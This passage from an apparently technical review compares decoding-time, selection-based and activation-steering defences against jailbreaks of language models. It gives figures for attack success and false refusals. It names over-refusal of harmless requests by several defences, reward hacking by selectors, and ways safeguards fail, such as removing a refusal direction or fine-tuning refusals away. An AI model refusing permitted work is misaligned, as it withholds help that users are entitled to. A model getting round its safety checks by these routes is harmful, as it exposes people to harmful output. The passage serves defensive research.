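Xu and colleagues tested the method against six kinds of jailbreak. Average attack success fell from 83% to 4% on Vicuna-7B and from 10% to 1% on Llama-2-7B-chat, both released in 2023. With a self-reminder instead, average attack success on Vicuna was 57%. The method made generating a token take 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama-2. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of following instructions, fell only from 6.70 to 6.63 on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama-2.

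These success rates may make SafeDecoding look more effective than it is, because the software counted any answer with a refusal phrase as a failed attack, and SafeDecoding works by producing refusal phrases. In 31 of 250 answers, the model first refused and then complied. That 12% is a high rate for a safeguard, though Xu and colleagues call such cases rare. The harm ratings from GPT-4 are better evidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for Vicuna's answers fell from 4.3 to 1.2.

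### Moving away from an unsafe model

SafeDecoding moves the probabilities towards a safe model. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SAFEINFER*, move them away from an unsafe one. They first add a vector to the model's activations, computed from examples of harmful questions with safe answers. They then fine-tune another model to answer harmful questions, and combine the two models' probabilities during decoding:

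C(x) = max[p_model(x), p_unsafe(x)] / Σ max[p_model(v), p_unsafe(v)]

p_new(x) ∝ p_model(x) − λC(x)

C is high for any token that either model favours, and λ sets how much of C to subtract. In the example above, suppose the unsafe model gives "Certainly" a probability of 90% and the other two tokens 5% each. With λ = 0.8, "Sorry" rises from 30% to 58% after rescaling. "Well" also rises, from 10% to 19%, because the rule penalises compliance without specifically favouring refusal.

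The tests on Llama-2-7B-chat used six sets of harmful questions, here asked directly and without a jailbreak. These are simple averages over the six sets:

| Method | Mean attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 29.6% |
| Activation shift only | 20.4% |
| SafeDecoding | 5.7% |
| Guided decoding only | 4.3% |
| SafeInfer (both parts) | 3.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the decoding rule. On one set, the activation shift alone raised the attack success rate from 43.0% to 45.6%. Banerjee's (2025) thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to Be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, reports that attack success and needless refusals were both lowest at a medium shift strength of about 0.5.

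A practical drawback is that the developer has to build and store a model that willingly answers harmful questions, and keep it from leaking.

### A small helper that acts throughout the answer

Fine-tuning and running a second copy of a large model both take a lot of compute. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) replace the copy with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They fine-tune it on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, so that it learns to stop partway through a harmful answer.

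The small model also speeds up generation through speculative sampling. It drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one parallel pass. The system keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first rejection. The large model can check several tokens together faster than it can generate them one at a time, so this saves time when the models mostly agree.

The system also uses how often the two models agree as a sign of a possible jailbreak. On harmless requests, it accepts most of the drafted tokens. On a jailbreak, the small model tends to draft a refusal while the large one tends to comply, so the share of accepted tokens falls. The system computes this share, called the match ratio, over short runs of tokens and uses it to choose how to combine the models' candidate lists. While the ratio is high, it uses the intersection of the two lists, much as SafeDecoding does,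 with a low α of 0.3 for the Llama-2 models. When the ratio drops, it uses their union and raises α to 0.8. The union helps because an intersection can discard a refusal word that the large model ranks low.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Measure | No defence | SafeDecoding | Speculative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, 20 harmful tokens already written | 34.2% | 34.5% | 5.8% |
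| False refusal, judged by a model | 20.0% | 28.4% | 20.8% |
| False refusal, counted by refusal phrases | 26.8% | 65.6% | 30.4% |
| Score on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.9% | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| Time per token, relative | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

SafeDecoding gave no protection once the model had begun a harmful answer. Its safety-tuned copy had learned to refuse at the start of an answer, so it helped little in the middle of one. The speculative method did much better because its helper had learned to recover and kept acting after the opening. The attack success rate still rose to 9.7% when the answer already contained 40 harmful tokens.

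The false-refusal figures come from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous. With SafeDecoding, nearly two thirds of the answers contained a refusal phrase, but the judging model classified fewer than half of those as real refusals, so many users would have received help along with a needless apology. The rise in judged refusals from 20.0% to 28.4% is more serious, and the original SafeDecoding study's tests of general helpfulness showed little sign of it.

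The small helper reduces performance most in mathematics. On Llama-2-13B-chat, it lowered the GSM8K score from 32.3% to 26.5%, a loss of almost a fifth, while SafeDecoding lowered it only to 31.5%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as preserving the model's ability. The score is also a poor measure of mathematical ability, because they computed it from word overlap with a reference solution. The same model had the largest speed gain, needing 29% less time per token.

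### Carrying probabilities between vocabularies

All the rules above compare two probabilities for the same token, so both models need the same vocabulary. This excludes many useful pairs. For example, a company may want to use one developer's chat model to make another developer's medical model more cautious, because fine-tuning on specialised data can weaken refusals. Deliberate fine-tuning can remove them quickly. Qi and colleagues raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9% with six training steps on 100 harmful examples.

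Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, get around the vocabulary problem by going through text. The software takes the safe model's 50 most probable next tokens, turns each into a string and looks up how the main model would encode that string. If the result is a single token, the software mixes the two probabilities:

p_new(x) ∝ α p_safe(x) + (1 − α) p_model(x)

This is SafeDecoding's formula rearranged, with α limited to between 0 and 1. If the string becomes several tokens in the main model's vocabulary, the default version drops it. This happened for about 12% of tokens in model pairs from different families. The system mixes the first six tokens this way for three different openings. The main model then finishes all three answers, and a small judge model picks the safest.

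The main tests used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the safe model. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from 2024. The middle column shows results for a much simpler method, which starts every answer with the same refusal phrase.

| Measure | No defence | Fixed refusal opening | ALIGNBEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, AdvBench (openly harmful) | 17.5% | 97.7% | 94.4% |
| Refused, HarmBench (openly harmful) | 15.0% | 82.0% | 79.6% |
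| Refused, WildJailbreak (disguised harmful) | 13.3% | – | 19.7% |
| Refused, OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 11.0% | 23.7% | 22.3% |
| Time per answer, relative | 1 | 2.4–3.2 | 5.1 |

On openly harmful requests, the fixed opening did as well as the second model in about half the time, with only slightly more false refusals. ALIGNBEAM's extra time would be worthwhile only if it helped on harder requests, but on disguised ones it added only 6.4 percentage points. *One Trigger Token Is Enough* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the fixed opening further, to a single token.

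Counting refusals also exaggerates how much harm the method prevented. The undefended base model often rambled instead of answering, so a judge model already rated 52.5% of its AdvBench answers as harmless. With ALIGNBEAM, that share rose to 98.3%, which is still a large improvement.

False refusals roughly doubled on OR-Bench-Hard. On XSTest, the refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 40.0%, but this is hard to interpret because Chawla and colleagues ran all 450 prompts, including unsafe requests that a model should refuse. Task accuracy barely changed, falling from 77.0% to 76.6% on GSM8K for a mathematics model and from 13.1% to 12.7% on medical questions for a medical one. The medical score was already so low that it had little room to fall. The accuracy tests also used a lighter mode, with one opening, no judge and a more permissive instruction to the safe model, so the full version might reduce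 accuracy more.

### Where these methods fail

ALIGNBEAM has the same trouble with later tokens as SafeDecoding. With six mixed tokens, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct would refuse and then give the harmful answer. Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens for this model, which made the problem less common but didn't remove it. They also attribute the poor results on WildJailbreak to the short mixing window, but mixing 20 tokens raised this model's refusals there by only 3.5 points. A likelier explanation is that the safe model also fails to detect the disguised requests, so it has no refusal to pass on.

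One possible remedy is to intervene again later in the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes reinserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn into a half-finished answer. This makes the model behave as if it were starting over and restores its tendency to refuse. Like the prompting methods, it relies on the model's existing refusal training.

Reasoning models are a further complication because their first tokens usually begin a chain of reasoning rather than the answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) studies these models by adding a safety phrase of one to eight tokens at the start of their output, or by changing the activations at the first token only.

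The quality of the helper limits every method that uses one. When Chawla and colleagues replaced their safe model with its base version, which has no refusal training, refusals on AdvBench fell from 94.4% to 69.4%. A helper can also be too weak. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model from 2024, SafeDecoding raised the share of harmless answers on HarmBench from 47.3% to 87.4% with a 7-billion-parameter helper, but only to 59.3% with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. ALIGNBEAM reached 80.2% with the smaller helper, but it refused 62.8% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 41.1% when it used the larger one.

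A helper can even make a well-trained model less safe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the post-trained version of the base model in the table, gave acceptable answers to 62.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts by itself and to 52.0% with ALIGNBEAM. Because of its own training, it handled disguised requests better than the smaller model whose probabilities ALIGNBEAM used. Developers of the strongest models will usually face this problem, since a smaller helper is likely to interpret a complicated request less accurately than the model it protects.

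The published tests provide little evidence about such models. They cover open-weight models released between 2023 and 2025, nearly all with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The largest was Llama-3.1-70B, on which ALIGNBEAM raised AdvBench refusals from 16.4% to 87.3%. Chawla and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to their method. Xu and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to SafeDecoding and suggest randomizing α and m to make this harder.

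A customer who receives only finished text cannot use any of these methods, even with ALIGNBEAM's translation between vocabularies. The methods also cannot protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads it can run it with ordinary decoding.

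## Generating several answers and choosing among them

A system can have the model write several complete answers and use a reward model to choose one, whereas a decoding rule has to act before the answer is complete. Customers who receive only finished text can also use this method. It helps only when the model sometimes gives a safe answer by itself and the reward model can identify that answer.

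### The distribution that selection aims for

Looking for the highest-scoring answer a model could possibly write would be a mistake, because a reward model sometimes gives a very high score to an answer that people would reject. Selection methods therefore aim for a compromise between the score and the model's original behavior:

p*(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / b)

Here x is the request and y is a complete answer. The original model gives that answer with probability p(y | x), the reward model gives it the score r(x, y), and p*(y | x) is its probability in the new distribution. The positive number b sets how closely the new distribution follows the original model. The scores hardly matter when b is large, but the highest-scoring answers take nearly all the probability when it is small. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each value by the total over all possible answers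 gives the probabilities.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers to some request are unsafe and score 0, and the rest are safe and score 1. With b = 0.5, each safe answer's weight grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the unsafe share falls to 5.5%. With b = 0.25 it falls to 0.8%.

The formula solves an optimisation problem. Let q be any distribution over answers, and let

F(q) = Σ q(y) r(x, y) − b × Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y | x)]

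The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from the original model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, maximise F by setting its derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero, with a constant η that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1:

r(x, y) − b × (log [q(y) / p(y | x)] + 1) + η = 0

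Solving for q(y) gives p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / b) times a constant, which is the distribution above. No system can compute this distribution exactly, because the constant depends on a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling, the simplest approximation, generates N answers independently and returns the one with the highest score. Increasing N has much the same effect as decreasing b.

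How far this can move the output from the original model has a simple limit. Rank each answer by u, the share of the model's answers that score lower. If no single answer has a noticeable probability, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for one sample, and the highest of N samples has density N × u^(N−1). The divergence from the original model is then

∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log [N u^(N−1)] du = log N − (N − 1)/N

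When some answers have a noticeable probability, this value is an upper bound. With natural logarithms, it is 1.20 for 8 answers, 3.17 for 64 and 5.91 for 1,000. Best-of-N also cannot make any answer more than N times as probable, because the answer must first appear among the samples. If a jailbreak reduces the probability of a safe answer to 1 in 10,000, choosing among eight samples raises it to at most 8 in 10,000.

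Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to a request 30% of the time, the samples are independent, and the selector always finds a safe answer if there is one. With eight samples, the system fails only if all eight are unsafe, which has a probability of 0.3⁸, or about 0.00007. If an attack raises the unsafe share to 95%, the probability of failure rises to 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. Reducing it below 1% would then take 90 samples, or 4,603 if the unsafe share were 99.9%.

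The 30% failure rate also has to hold for each request separately. If a model always fails on 30% of requests and never on the others, its average failure rate is still 30%, but extra samples prevent none of the failures.

A perfect selector that could also refuse would need only one sample to be safe. It would block 30% of the answers and let no harmful ones through. Extra samples would let it give more users an answer.

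### When the selector makes mistakes

Now suppose the selector is a guard classifier that accepts 95% of safe answers and 5% of unsafe ones. The system returns the first answer the classifier accepts, or refuses if the classifier rejects them all. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, the outcomes are as follows.

| Unsafe share | Answers generated | Refusal | Harmful answer | Safe answer |
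|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 32.0% | 1.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 8 | 0.01% | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 95% | 1 | 90.5% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| 95% | 8 | 45.0% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

In the first case, the extra samples are clearly worth having. In the second, they make a harmful answer almost six times as likely, because each one gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. With unlimited samples, half the returned answers would be harmful.

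However, the number of rejected answers can help detect an attack. The classifier would reject about seven of eight answers under attack, compared with two or three in the first case. A system that refused whenever the classifier rejected most of the answers would refuse few ordinary requests and stop most of these attacks.

### Over-optimisation of the reward model

The table assumes that the classifier's error rates don't depend on the number of samples. When a system picks the highest-scoring answer, its errors get worse as N grows, because the chosen answer is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

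Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much this can cost. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the model's ordinary answers to a request (the root of the mean squared error). Because best-of-N can make an overrated answer up to N times as probable, the average error on the answers it selects can reach √N × ε. Without constants and a logarithmic factor, their bound on how far the result falls short of an ideal method is

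shortfall ≈ R × C / N + ε × √N

R is the highest possible quality score. C is the average factor by which the ideal method makes its answers more probable than the original model does. For example, if the ideal method returns only safe answers and 70% of the original model's answers are safe, C is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. An attack that leaves only 5% safe raises C to 20. The first term shrinks as more samples make it likelier that a good answer is among them, and the second grows as misleading scores take over. With R × C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are:

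| Answers generated | R × C / N | ε × √N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

So an attack makes more samples necessary, and with more samples the reward model's errors do more harm. Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that in some cases best-of-N does lose about as much as the second term. Even with the best choice of N, its shortfall can be as large as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method has a shortfall proportional to ε. For an error of 0.001, these shortfalls are about 0.01 and 0.001, again ignoring constants.

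Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the exponential in the target distribution with a straight line:

p_new(y | x) = p(y | x) × max[0, (r(x, y) − λ) / β]

The program draws N answers and uses them to find the cutoff λ at which the average weight is 1. It then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. The number β controls how cautious the method is. If scores run from 0 to 10 and β is 1, the straight line makes no answer more than about 10 times as probable, whereas an exponential with b = 1 can favour an answer by a factor of about 22,000. The lower limit protects against rare answers with mistakenly high scores. For a fixed β, the guaranteed quality doesn't fall as N grows.

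The main experiments used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. The table shows the change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K with a budget of 8,192 answers per question.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
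| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing among 8,192 answers gave worse results than taking the first one. The pessimistic method prevented this, but using a better reward model helped much more than changing the selection rule. Many of the differences between the two rules were not statistically significant, and the comparison favored the pessimistic method by using the best β for each case.

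Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that this rise and fall in quality is inevitable in a broad class of selection methods, not just best-of-N. They recommend hedging, which means relying less on the highest scores, and their HedgeTune algorithm finds the setting at which the true reward peaks. To use it, a developer needs some measure of true quality, such as human ratings. A setting that suits ordinary requests may also be wrong under attack, because an attacker can look for requests on which the reward model makes larger errors.

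### Searching over partial answers

Instead of waiting for complete answers, a system can score partial ones and steer the model away from harm early. The difficulty is that the first few words often say little about where an answer is going. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, deal with this by looking ahead. At each step, the program takes the k most probable next tokens, has the model continue each one for another l tokens, and scores the result:

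score(y_t) = log p(y₁ … y_t | x) + λ × h(y₁ … y_t₊l, x)

The function h is a reward model's rating of the longer text, and λ sets how much that rating affects the score. The program keeps the token with the highest score, discards the continuations and moves to the next position.

The experiments used MPT-7B-instruct, an open-weight model from 2023, with reward models of only 125 million parameters. Human raters judged the answers to harmful questions and ordinary requests, drawn from the HarmfulQ and HH-RLHF datasets respectively.

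| Method | Harmless answers, HarmfulQ | Helpful answers, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 33% |
| Safety prompt | 63% | 60% |
| Choosing among finished answers for harmlessness | 40% | 53% |
| DeAL, harmlessness reward | 100% | 23% |
| DeAL, helpfulness reward | 20% | 77% |
| DeAL, reward trained on both | 100% | 67% |

Choosing among finished answers did not improve harmlessness, although it used the same reward model as the search that reached 100%. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues explain that by the end of generation there may be no good candidate left. The comparison is somewhat unfair to best-of-N, because the candidates came from beam search, which keeps the most probable sequences and often produces near-copies of one answer.

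The search was also more robust to a simple attack that requires only text access and no optimisation. Under this attack, 73% of answers were harmless with DeAL, compared with 20% with the safety prompt and 17% with no defence. With DeAL, the model still gave harmful answers to 27% of the questions, even though the attack was not designed to defeat the search.

Adding search to ordinary safety training can make answers safer than training alone. On the smaller Dolly-v2-3B, training with the joint reward model gave 80% harmless and 70% helpful answers, while DeAL with the same reward model gave 83% and 53%. Using both gave 93% and 70%. However, search takes much more computation. In another of the study's tasks, DeAL generated 32 tokens ahead for each of 10 candidates, or about 320 tokens for every one it kept.

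Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, avoid the lookahead. Their method, SEAT, uses a reward model that rates all the candidate next tokens in one pass, and by default it runs four answers, or branches, in parallel. For each branch, the program adds up the probability that the model gives to risky tokens:

U_t = Σ p(v) × [1 − s(v)]

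Here p(v) is the model's probability for candidate token v, and s(v) is a safety rating between 0 and 1. A single high value of U may mean nothing. In an answer about stopping a program on Linux, for example, the name of the usual command looks violent. SEAT therefore keeps a running average:

R_t = ρ × R_t₋₁ + (1 − ρ) × U_t

With ρ = 0.8 and a risk so far of 0.1, one step with a risk of 0.9 raises R to 0.26, whereas five such steps in a row raise it to 0.64. The program converts R into a safety score, partly by comparing each branch with the others. It refuses if all the branches' scores fall below a threshold at the same time, and otherwise returns the safest branch.

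The tests on Vicuna-7B used four families of jailbreaks and the harmless requests in XSTest and OR-Bench. The last three rows show the results with parts of the method removed.

| Method | Attack success, range over four families | False refusal, XSTest | False refusal, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | 0–4% | 62% | 100% |
| SEAT | 0–6% | 3% | 9% |
| SEAT without comparison between branches | 2–10% | 41% | 65% |
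| SEAT without comparison or running average | 0–4% | 93% | 85% |
| SEAT without running average, absolute risk score or refusal | 64–82% | – | – |

The last row matches the calculation for a model under heavy attack. When nearly every branch is unsafe, even the safest one is harmful most of the time, so the protection depends mainly on the decision to refuse. The running average and the comparison between branches keep the method from refusing too many harmless requests.

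On Llama-2-7B-chat, SEAT had attack success rates of 2% to 8% and false refusal rates of 10% and 26%. On a mixture of mostly harmless requests, it took 29.2 seconds per request, compared with 23.3 for ordinary decoding. Harmful requests took slightly less time with SEAT because many ended in an early refusal.

The false refusal rates come from counting refusal phrases, so they may be too high, as in Wang and colleagues' tests of SafeDecoding. Tan and colleagues also studied SEAT's settings on some of the attacks and harmless requests from their main results, so the chosen settings may suit these tests unusually well. They acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to the fixed thresholds.

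### Rolling back after a warning

A chatbot usually shows its answer while the model is still writing it, which makes late corrections awkward. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore holds back the latest 40 tokens in a buffer, and a guard classifier checks the text every 20 tokens. If the classifier finds a problem, the system deletes the buffer, returns the model to its earlier state and generates that stretch again, up to five times, while the user sees only a pause.

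The simplest way to regenerate text is to sample again, but the model may well repeat the mistake. Hu and colleagues instead ask the model to criticise its previous text, starting with an apologetic phrase. The criticism becomes part of the answer and changes what the model is likely to write next. They tested several options with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the BeaverTails dataset. The quality score is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the answer to one that GPT-4o had written itself.

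| Action after a warning | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample again | 10.1% | 58.3% | 66 |
| Insert the apologetic phrase | 6.1% | 55.2% | 54 |
| Ask for self-criticism | 5.8% | 54.7% | 58 |
| Self-criticism with the apologetic phrase | 4.5% | 56.0% | 57 |
| Move token scores away from an unsafe model | 4.6% | 49.6% | 58 |

Without any intervention, 12.3% of answers were harmful, so sampling again prevented fewer than a fifth of them. If each new attempt had been independent and had a 50% chance of being safe, five attempts would have removed nearly all the harm. The harmful answers were evidently concentrated in cases where the text before the buffer, or the request itself, made a harmful continuation very likely. In those cases, resampling can help only after the context changes.

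Intervening only after a warning also prevented much of the damage that constant intervention does. When the system moved token scores away from the unsafe model's at full strength throughout every answer, 6.6% of answers were still harmful and the quality score fell almost to zero.

A longer buffer worked better than more attempts. With a 20-token buffer, the harmful share stayed at about 4.5% however many times the system retried. With a single attempt and longer buffers, the share fell to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens, though quality gradually declined. A longer buffer lets the system delete more of the passage that led to the harm. Text that has left the buffer is already on the user's screen, so rollback cannot undo harm that the classifier detects late.

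### Setting a safety budget

A developer who wants answers to be both helpful and harmless has to decide how much weight to give each goal. In DeAL, putting 75% of the weight on the harmlessness reward made every HarmfulQ answer harmless but only 34% of HH-RLHF answers helpful. Equal weights made 77% of HarmfulQ answers harmless and 48% of HH-RLHF answers helpful. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies such weights to the token probabilities of several models, each trained for one objective. With either method, the developer has to guess which weights will be safe enough.

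Chittepu and colleagues start from the safety requirement and calculate the weight. Their method, LARA, uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. The developer sets a budget τ, the highest acceptable average cost, and the system ranks answers by

r(x, y) − λ × c(x, y)

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets how heavily harm counts against an answer. To find it, the developer collects a small set of typical requests and has the model answer each one several times. For any λ, a program can reweight these answers by exp[(r − λc)/b] and calculate the average harm score c. That average never rises as λ grows, so the program can find the right value by binary search, raising λ if the average is above the limit and lowering it if the average is below. The program can reuse the same answers at every step.

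The table shows results for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with 20 answers per request. The cost scale has no natural zero, and lower values mean less harm.

| Budget τ | Price λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | – |

The method met every budget that was achievable with the model's answers. Near the strictest of these budgets, the tradeoff worsens steeply for little gain in safety, because even the model's safest answers are only slightly safer than the ones already chosen. To meet a stricter budget, a developer needs a different model or a system that can refuse.

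Chittepu and colleagues also had other models judge the answers to 1,024 requests. When separate models scored reward and cost, best-of-N with the calculated λ gave the best balance among the inference-time methods, although Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with λ, even when λ was zero. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. That is plausible, but the reductions in cost score may also be too small to matter in practice. Human ratings would help to settle this.

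The budget also limits only the average cost. If 99 answers have a cost of −4.2 and one has a cost of 15.8, the average is exactly −4.0, so a system with a budget of −4 can give one very harmful answer in a hundred. In addition, λ is right only for requests like those in the calibration set, and an attacker would choose requests as different from those as possible. Chittepu and colleagues suggest setting λ deliberately high to allow for differences, but they don't analyse how well this works.

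### What the formal guarantees assume

A limit on each answer would be stronger than a limit on the average. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, prove that a system can meet such a limit "almost surely", which in mathematics means with probability 1. Each token adds a cost of zero or more, and the system keeps track of the remaining budget z:

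z_t₊₁ = (z_t − cost_t) / γ

γ discounts later costs. With γ = 1 and a budget of 10, costs of 3, 4 and 2 leave 7, then 3, then 1. Another cost of 2 would exceed the budget, and the method gives any answer that does so an infinite penalty. The theorem follows almost directly, because any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make a policy's average penalty infinite. If the best possible policy has a finite average penalty, it must therefore exceed the budget with probability 0.

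The theorem therefore assumes that some policy can stay within the budget and that the system has found the best one. Software can only approximate that policy. The program, InferenceGuard, does so by sampling several short continuations at a time and keeping the most promising. When it can't score unfinished text directly, it uses a small network trained on the model's activations to predict whether the answer will stay within budget. It also replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one.

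On the PKU-SafeRLHF test requests, InferenceGuard kept 100% of answers within budget for Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, and 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, which had none. About one in eleven Alpaca-7B answers exceeded the budget, which would almost never happen under the ideal policy.

Both figures also depend on the cost model, which defines what counts as safe, guides the search and scores the result. If it gives a harmful answer a low cost, the answer counts as safe in both the theorem and the test. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work, which matters because jailbreaks are likely to produce text unlike the cost model's training data.

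SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, offers a guarantee about attacks instead. The system makes several copies of a request, changes some characters at random in each, and has the model answer them all. It then takes a majority vote on whether the answers are jailbroken and returns one that agrees with the majority. The guarantee assumes that a jailbreak stops working once enough of its characters change. If each altered copy defeats the attack independently with probability a, the vote among N copies (N odd) protects the user with probability

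Σ C(N, k) × aᵏ × (1 − a)^(N−k), summed over every k greater than N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. With nine copies and a = 0.8, this is 98%. With a = 0.4, it is only 27%, worse than the 40% from a single altered copy, because voting amplifies whichever outcome is more common.

SmoothLLM assumes that changing a few characters in a prompt will break an attack. This is a reasonable assumption for attacks that rely on an exact string of characters, which an attacker with access to the weights can find by optimisation. It is much less reliable for attacks in ordinary language, because a model can still understand a sentence with a few wrong letters. In Tan and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, SmoothLLM let through 10% of the attacks that used an optimised string, but between 82% and 100% of those in three families that used readable text. It also refused 38% of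 the harmless requests in XSTest and 74% of those in OR-Bench.

The result for Llama-2 is harder to explain. One family of readable attacks succeeded 96% of the time against SmoothLLM but only 10% of the time against a filter that blocks improbable text. Such a filter should let readable requests through, so the undefended model probably resisted most of these attacks. SmoothLLM's character changes may have hidden words that normally lead the model to refuse.

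Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check, also from 2023, gives a guarantee for a filter that checks requests. As Tan and colleagues summarise it, the method erases selected tokens and runs a safety filter on what remains. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the request. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, so whichever tokens the attacker chooses, the system catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches harmful requests with nothing added.

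The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker rewrites the request itself, because then no shortened version contains the original. The extra checks also increase false refusals. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless requests. The real figure would be lower because the versions resemble one another, but not below 1%.

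Covering more kinds of attack quickly increases the number of checks. For text added at the end of a request, that number grows linearly with the number of tokens covered. If an attacker may insert tokens anywhere, the system has to check every combination of tokens that might have been inserted, which means 20,876 checks for a 50-token request with up to three insertions.

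## Adding or removing directions in the model's activations

A developer who controls the running model can make refusals more likely by adding a vector, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. Unlike choosing among answers, this method changes the model's own computation. Researchers call it activation steering, and SafeInfer's activation shift is one example.

### Making a steering vector

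To find a vector for refusal, the developer runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. The software records the activation for each request at the same layer and token position, averages each set and subtracts:

v = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

When the model later answers a user, the software adds a multiple of v to the running activation h:

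h′ = h + a × v

The number a sets the strength of the steering. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two harmless requests give the activations (2, 0) and (4, 0), with a mean of (3, 0), and two harmful ones give (0, 3) and (2, 3), with a mean of (1, 3). The difference between the means is v = (−2, 3). Suppose the model refuses whenever the second number is above 2. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that its activation is (3, 1), and the model answers it. Steering with a = 0.5 moves the activation to (2, 2.5), and the model refuses.

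### How far one direction governs refusal

The main evidence that this works in real models comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate vector at every layer and at several token positions after the request. They then kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on separate requests.

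Adding this vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the exercises could be dangerous. After the direction was removed from the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply. Removal is the stronger evidence that the models use this direction to refuse. Adding a large enough vector might disrupt a model in many ways, but removing one direction out of thousands would have little effect unless the model depended on it.

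*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two later results, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. A jailbreak may therefore suppress a model's refusal while the model's activations still represent the request as harmful.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model cannot do. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. Using a different direction mainly changed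 how the model worded its refusals, for example whether it cited safety or pointed out that it wasn't human.

Their test also shows that steering increased refusals of harmless requests about as much as refusals of harmful ones. They chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests so that the unsteered model refused half of each. With steering, Gemma-2-9B refused 92% to 100% of the harmful requests and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction, so the share of correct decisions stayed at about 50%.

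### Why constant steering causes false refusals

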